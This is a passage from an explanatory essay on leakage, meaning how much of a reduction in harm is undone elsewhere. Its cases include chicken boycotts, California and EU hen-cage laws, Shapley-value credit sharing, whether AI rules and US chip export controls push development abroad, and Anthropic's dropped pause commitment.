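If someone stops eating chicken, farmers may not cut production by the same amount. The drop in demand lowers the price slightly, so other people buy a little more and farmers produce less. The split between these two effects depends on the same elasticities as in the forest example, but with their roles reversed. For a small reduction in purchases, the boycott's leakage rate is the fraction of the meat that other buyers take up, D/(S + D), where D is now the size of the elasticity of demand for meat and S is the elasticity of supply.

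Suppose the elasticity of supply is 1 and the elasticity of demand is −0.2. If a group of people gives up 100 kilos of chicken, others eat about 17 kilos more and farmers produce about 83 kilos less. If campaigners instead close a farm that produced 100 kilos, other farmers replace about 83 kilos. For small changes in one market, the two leakage rates, here about 17 and 83 percent, always add up to 100 percent. Persuading people to buy less therefore works well in markets where closing farms achieves little because buyers will pay almost any price.

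A single shopper's effect is again an average. A shop that orders chickens in crates of 20 won't change its order for most lost sales, but about one lost sale in 20 will cut the order by a whole crate. One person's purchases can therefore matter, although an uneaten chicken doesn't always mean that farmers raise one fewer.

The calculation covers one product at a time. If someone replaces beef with chicken, more animals may suffer, because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. That substitution could easily matter more than how other buyers respond.

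### When farm-animal laws move production

California offers a good test because its rules restricted how farmers could keep hens but not how many eggs people could eat. In 2008 voters approved a law requiring that hens have enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs, starting in January 2015. Using 16 years of monthly data, Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimated in *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare* that by July 2016 the state's number of laying hens and its egg production were both about 35 percent lower than they would have been without the law.

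California's first hen-housing law initially appeared to cause leakage, as farmers began taking hens out of cages years before the deadline and shops replaced the missing eggs with eggs from other states. A second California law required imported eggs to meet the same standard. According to Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* (2017), many imports stopped when the rules took effect, because not all out-of-state farmers complied. Eggs became scarcer, and their average price between December 2014 and September 2016 was about 22 percent higher than it would have been without the rules. The gap had narrowed to about 9 percent by the end of that period.

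So production could leave California after 2015, but eggs from the old cages could no longer legally replace it. The import rule worked like a border adjustment. AgWeb's *Happy Hens, Fewer Eggs, Higher Prices* says the rule was meant to protect California's egg farmers, so the industry's and the hens' interests coincided.

A farmer outside California who already had some roomier cages could still get around the rule by sending the eggs from those cages to California and selling the rest in other states, without improving conditions for any hens. Mullally and Lusk measured production and prices, which can't show how often this happened, so their 35 percent is neither a leakage rate nor a measure of how much better off hens were.

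The European Union's ban on conventional hen cages, which took effect in 2012, did not apply to imported eggs. Egg producers warned that imports would surge. Imports did rise in 2012, but they soon fell back, and in most years they amount to well under 1 percent of EU production.

The cages themselves may have moved instead. The EU had no scheme for scrapping them, so farmers could sell them to anyone, and buyers in Africa and Asia were interested. Ferguson (2023), in *Unconstrained trade*, compared exports of poultry-keeping equipment with exports of other farm machinery. Relative to the other machinery, a country's exports of poultry-keeping equipment outside the EU were about 43 percent higher in the year its ban took effect than five years earlier.

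The trade data don't separate cages from other poultry equipment, or used equipment from new, so some of the increase could be modern cages. Ferguson thinks this unlikely, because European farmers needed that equipment themselves at the time, and trade in it between EU countries rose by 174 percent. But even exports of old battery cages wouldn't prove that more hens ended up in such cages. The buyers might otherwise have bought new battery cages, or kept hens in something worse. Ferguson acknowledges that the effect on hens abroad could be good or bad.

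British egg producers now make the same objection to a further reform. In December 2025 the government published plans to consult on phasing out "enriched" cages in England, the larger cages that replaced battery cages. The British Egg Industry Council replied that a ban "risks simply exporting food production overseas", as Poultry News reported. Britain still allows imports of eggs from caged hens, and the council says nobody could enforce an import ban on eggs in prepared foods. The industry has an interest in opposing the ban, and its earlier fears about imports didn't come true. But leakage could well be higher this time, because the 2012 ban covered the whole EU, including Britain, while Britain would now be acting without many of its neighbours, where enriched cages are still common.

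### Sharing the credit

The opposite problem to replaceability arises when a result needs several people, none of whom could have been replaced. Suppose a campaigner persuades a donor to give $1 million, and the donor relies on a researcher to find a good charity. If any one of the three had been missing, the charity would have received nothing. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, and their impacts add up to $3 million.

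Some effective altruists propose dividing the credit by Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain it with two farmers who can lift a rock only together. The first to arrive can't lift it alone, so the second appears to lift the whole rock. The Shapley value is each participant's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival, so each farmer gets half the credit. In the donation example, each participant gets credit for a third of the $1 million.

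Shapley values also give credit to people who were replaceable. If two equally good surgeons, both otherwise idle, could fill a hospital's only post, neither has any counterfactual impact, because the other would have done the job. A surgeon adds something only if she arrives after the hospital and before the other surgeon, which happens in one of the six orders in which the three could arrive. Each surgeon therefore gets a sixth of the credit, and the hospital gets the remaining two-thirds.

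Supporters of Shapley values argue that they lead to better decisions as well as tidier accounts. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If each expects the other to join the shared project and takes credit for all 15 units, both choose it, and they produce 15 in total. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only half of the shared project, or 7.5 units, so both choose the separate projects and together produce 20.

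Defenders of counterfactual impact reply that individual impacts were never supposed to add up to the total. Alice's impact is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been if she had not acted, including whatever Bob would have done in that case. Their joint impact is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been if neither had acted. These are different comparisons, so the numbers don't have to match. Alice's options also include calling Bob and agreeing to switch, which would gain 5 units.

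The disagreement matters most when one person has already committed. If Alice has paid her $1,000 and can't get it back, Bob is choosing between adding 15 units and adding 10, so he should finish the shared project. Applying the Shapley value mechanically would lead him to choose the worse option. Its supporters answer that an irrevocable payment should be treated as background, not as a contribution still to be shared, and with that change the two methods agree about Bob. But large funders are seldom in his position, because they give every year and adjust to one another's plans. Counterfactual impact seems to me the right guide to a single decision, provided it includes those reactions, while Shapley values are more useful for preventing several organisations from each claiming the same donation.

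Shapley values also require information that donors often don't have. The farmers know it takes two people to lift the rock. Côté and Steuwer contrast this with campaigns against harmful customs such as child marriage, which families may follow mainly because everyone else does. Once enough families stop, the custom can collapse quickly, as foot-binding did in China within a generation. But nobody knows in advance how many families it will take, and without that number nobody can calculate what each possible group of donors would achieve.

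## Would rules on AI send development or computing power elsewhere?

Nobody has published a leakage rate for an AI rule. Technology companies still warn governments about regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's activity or legal location to fall under weaker rules. The legal scholar Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that OpenAI told the US government regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to countries with little oversight.

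Warnings that rules on AI will send development or computing power elsewhere tend not to distinguish between four kinds of movement. A company can move its headquarters and staff, a developer can build its data centres in another country, users can switch to a foreign model, or a rival can take the lead when one developer slows down. Any of these can happen without the others.

### What can move, and how easily

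A company can change its legal home with some paperwork, but its investors, customers and engineers may not follow. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology founders, in which 43 percent of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Many of them may never move, and Tech Nation's evidence to Parliament focused on shortages of capital and specialist staff. The legal scholar Anu Bradford similarly attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, AI rules have only a modest influence on where founders settle.

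Data centres are more mobile, at least before anyone builds them, because their users can be thousands of kilometres away. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). But a data centre needs a site, a lot of electricity and advanced chips, and only a few companies make the chips and their memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that buyers have ordered far more than these companies can make in 2026, and that some buyers are offering double the usual price.

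If a government blocks a data centre while chips are scarce, the manufacturer sells the same chips to the next customer, and total compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) hardly changes. This resembles the waterbed effect under a fixed emissions cap. If electricity is scarcer than chips, the next customer may not have enough power to run them, in which case total compute falls.

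On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These votes could test whether local opposition displaces data centres, but nobody has measured whether developers built the unwanted ones elsewhere, and a month is too short to find out. A new data centre in the next county would count as leakage only if the developer would not have built it anyway. Moving a data centre also moves its water use and its pressure on electricity bills, but the risks from a powerful AI model are much the same whichever county houses the chips.

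Users can switch fastest, since trying another chatbot takes minutes, though businesses that have built a model into their own software switch more slowly. The RAND Corporation estimates that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, an article from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites this estimate. The increase followed the arrival of a cheap, capable model, so it shows how quickly users can switch but not that a rule would make them do so.

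If one developer slows down, rivals can take the lead just by keeping up their pace, even if no development or computing power moves elsewhere. This is easiest when they are close behind. Abiri notes that the best US model's advantage over the best Chinese one on one public leaderboard shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But a rival that wants to speed up needs more compute, which the chip shortage makes hard to get.

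### Rules tied to a market

In their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between states and companies as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either accepts it or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. A company that finds the result too burdensome can still leave the market, as Google did in China when it refused to comply with censorship laws.

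The last step affects the earlier ones because a company has a reason to move if it expects the government to tolerate evasion. If it expects the law to still apply after it moves, it would pay for the move and gain nothing.

Moving abroad lets a developer avoid some rules but not others. If a country requires a permit to train large models on its territory, a developer can avoid the requirement by training them abroad. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models instead apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A French developer that moves to Texas still has those duties if it sells in France. It can avoid them only by giving up its European customers, which costs far more than relocating. California's egg rules also applied to out-of-state producers once they covered imports.

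Lancieri and colleagues point out that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. How much this protects Europeans depends on the harm. Keeping out a chatbot that gives bad medical advice protects European users. But if a model helps someone design a pathogen, Europeans are exposed no matter where the company sold it, and the EU has lost its influence over the seller. A market rule also doesn't stop a company from selling a less careful version in other countries, or from using a dangerous model only inside its own offices abroad.

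### US chip controls as a test

The closest thing to a measurement of leakage in AI comes from US controls on chip exports to China, which have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. The controls aim to limit China's compute, so the "harm" here is compute held by Chinese companies, whether or not the reader agrees with that aim.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, first adapted its products. It made the A800 and H800 with slower connections between chips, which put them just outside the rule, and Chinese customers bought roughly 240,000 before the US government extended the rule to cover them a year later. Nvidia then made the weaker H20, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of those before the government restricted them too in April 2025.

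*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology, adds up the computing power Chinese companies obtained by each route. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Route | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
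| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. More than a third of it sits outside China.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a higher figure for smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute, not counting chips rented abroad. Indictments and press reports account for almost 300,000 of the 660,000. The rest depends mainly on how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers' central guess is that about a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

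Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres without smuggling, because US rules generally allowed it. The ChinaTalk article suggests that these chips are probably too far away for large-scale training. A reader commented that distance shouldn't prevent training, and that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the more likely obstacle.

On November 16, 2026, the US government extended its export controls on AI chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers will need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. Exporters will also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though US-headquartered companies are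 exempt if they file monthly reports. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the US export-control bureau called the change a "logical extension" of its existing rules.

Two days later, Malaysia's government said that data centres there must comply with the US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The United States can apply its rules to data centres abroad because the chips are American designs with few good substitutes, and a country that only hosts data centres couldn't do the same.

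The remaining route is for China to make its own chips. Chinese suppliers are on track for nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). But because foreign chips can barely enter the Chinese market, a large share of it may still be a small number of chips. US controls are not the only cause of the shift to Chinese suppliers, since the Chinese government has also restricted Nvidia imports and encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips.

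In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They put its compute at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

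Huawei can't simply respond to high prices by making more chips, because it lacks advanced memory and its chips do less with the memory they have. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplies in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In terms of the leakage formula, Chinese chipmakers have a low elasticity of supply. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 at the earliest. Supply usually becomes more elastic as companies build new factories, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build them.

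Calculating a leakage rate from these figures would require knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls. If the controls prevented legal sales of 3 million H100-equivalents and caused all the smuggling and renting in the table, then smuggling and renting replaced about 49 percent of the lost sales. If the controls prevented sales of 6 million, the figure is about 25 percent. Both percentages would be lower if Chinese companies would have rented some foreign chips anyway, for instance to serve customers abroad, and higher if the controls led to extra production in China. The compute gap suggests that the controls still have a substantial effect, but part of the gap would exist without them because American companies have spent so heavily.

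### If one developer stops

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". In that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. The company now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

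Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than rivals in its announcement. It wrote that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that one company may be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone. It still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or if every competitor that will soon match it has strong safeguards and Anthropic's fall short.

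The argument that rivals would go ahead anyway describes leakage only if rivals would do more, or work less carefully, because Anthropic paused. For example, they might win its customers and spend the revenue on training. If rivals would do exactly the same work whether or not Anthropic paused, the leakage rate is zero and the pause removes Anthropic's share of the risk, though the world may still be very dangerous.

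If one company pauses, how much more its rivals could do depends partly on what happens to its chips. If the company gives up its data centre contracts, rivals can take them over. If it keeps the chips and uses them for safety research, rivals gain customers but have to find the extra compute elsewhere, which is difficult in 2026.

The next term in the formula is the harm per unit, which here depends on how careful rivals are compared with the developer that pauses. Suppose rivals take on 60 percent of the abandoned work. If they are equally careful, leakage is 60 percent. If they create twice as much risk for the same work, leakage is 120 percent and the pause makes the world less safe. Anthropic's argument holds only if leakage exceeds 100 percent, and there is no published estimate of either the share of work rivals would take on or their relative risk.

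The formula leaves out copying, because a logger can cut trees without drawing on a neighbour's work. But AI developers learn a great deal from one another's published research, former employees and released models. Suppose the same pause also deprives rivals of progress they would have copied, equal to 40 percent of the abandoned work. Their net increase is then 20 percent of that work, and at twice the risk the leakage rate is 40 percent rather than 120. This effect is strongest when the company that pauses is well ahead. If two companies share the lead and only one pauses, rivals can still copy the other.

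This is one reason Anthropic's place among the leading developers matters. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, said Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the dropped commitment. A leading company's speed may affect how fast its rivals move. If every leading developer assumes the others will continue, each has a reason not to stop, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and concludes that governments and the rest of the industry have to act too.

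### Does regulation hand the lead to China?

Governments make the same argument about countries. ITIF argues that rules in Europe and elsewhere drain American companies of money and engineers while their Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home". Its main example is Meta, which spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to a year's work by 355 full-time engineers.

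That is expensive, but Meta had about 70,000 employees at the time, and the Act is a competition law that has little to do with AI safety. The article gives no estimate of how much Chinese companies gained as a result. China also regulates AI. Abiri notes that it has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. But he reports that most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks, so the delay may now be short.

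Abiri argues that deregulating to win a race makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and arriving first brings more security than rushing destroys. He rejects all three assumptions. The strongest part of his argument is the evidence that leads are brief. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains less time by defending it and loses less by giving it up. But brief leads also mean that rivals are well placed to take over when someone slows down.

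Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow developers is weaker. Much of it comes from cars, medicines and finance. He reports that companies completing a British regulatory trial scheme for financial products attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but those companies may have been stronger to begin with. A survey he presents as early evidence about AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. Abiri and ITIF disagree about how much AI development in China has risen because of rules elsewhere, but neither measures it.

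### When rules spread

Leakage can be negative, meaning that a rule also reduces harm elsewhere, if other companies or states copy it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its original policy by adopting broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

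It is unclear how much credit Anthropic deserves for this. The British government was also asking AI companies for safety policies in autumn 2023, so some would probably have written one anyway. If Anthropic's pause commitment encouraged others to make promises, dropping it may encourage them to weaken theirs, and any estimate of the commitment's effect should include that.

When one large market sets a strict standard, a company may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to make two versions of a product, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers. This spread of a state's rules through the market is known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that it will happen with AI soon, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy. They see President Trump's January 2025 order, which revoked several of the previous administration's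 safety measures, as encouraging companies to move to the United States. They expect countries to keep separate rules on matters such as compute and training data, and to cooperate in smaller groups when they benefit from it.

Joint action on AI reduces displacement, as wider coverage does for carbon pricing, because it leaves fewer places for the activity to go. A handful of companies and countries now control most of the chips and the leading models, so an agreement would need fewer members than one on carbon. According to the IFP analysis, about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But members would need to check on one another, and a training run is harder to see from outside than a steelworks. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only when it has "strong evidence" about all competitors with highly capable models, and the company acknowledges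 in its policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.
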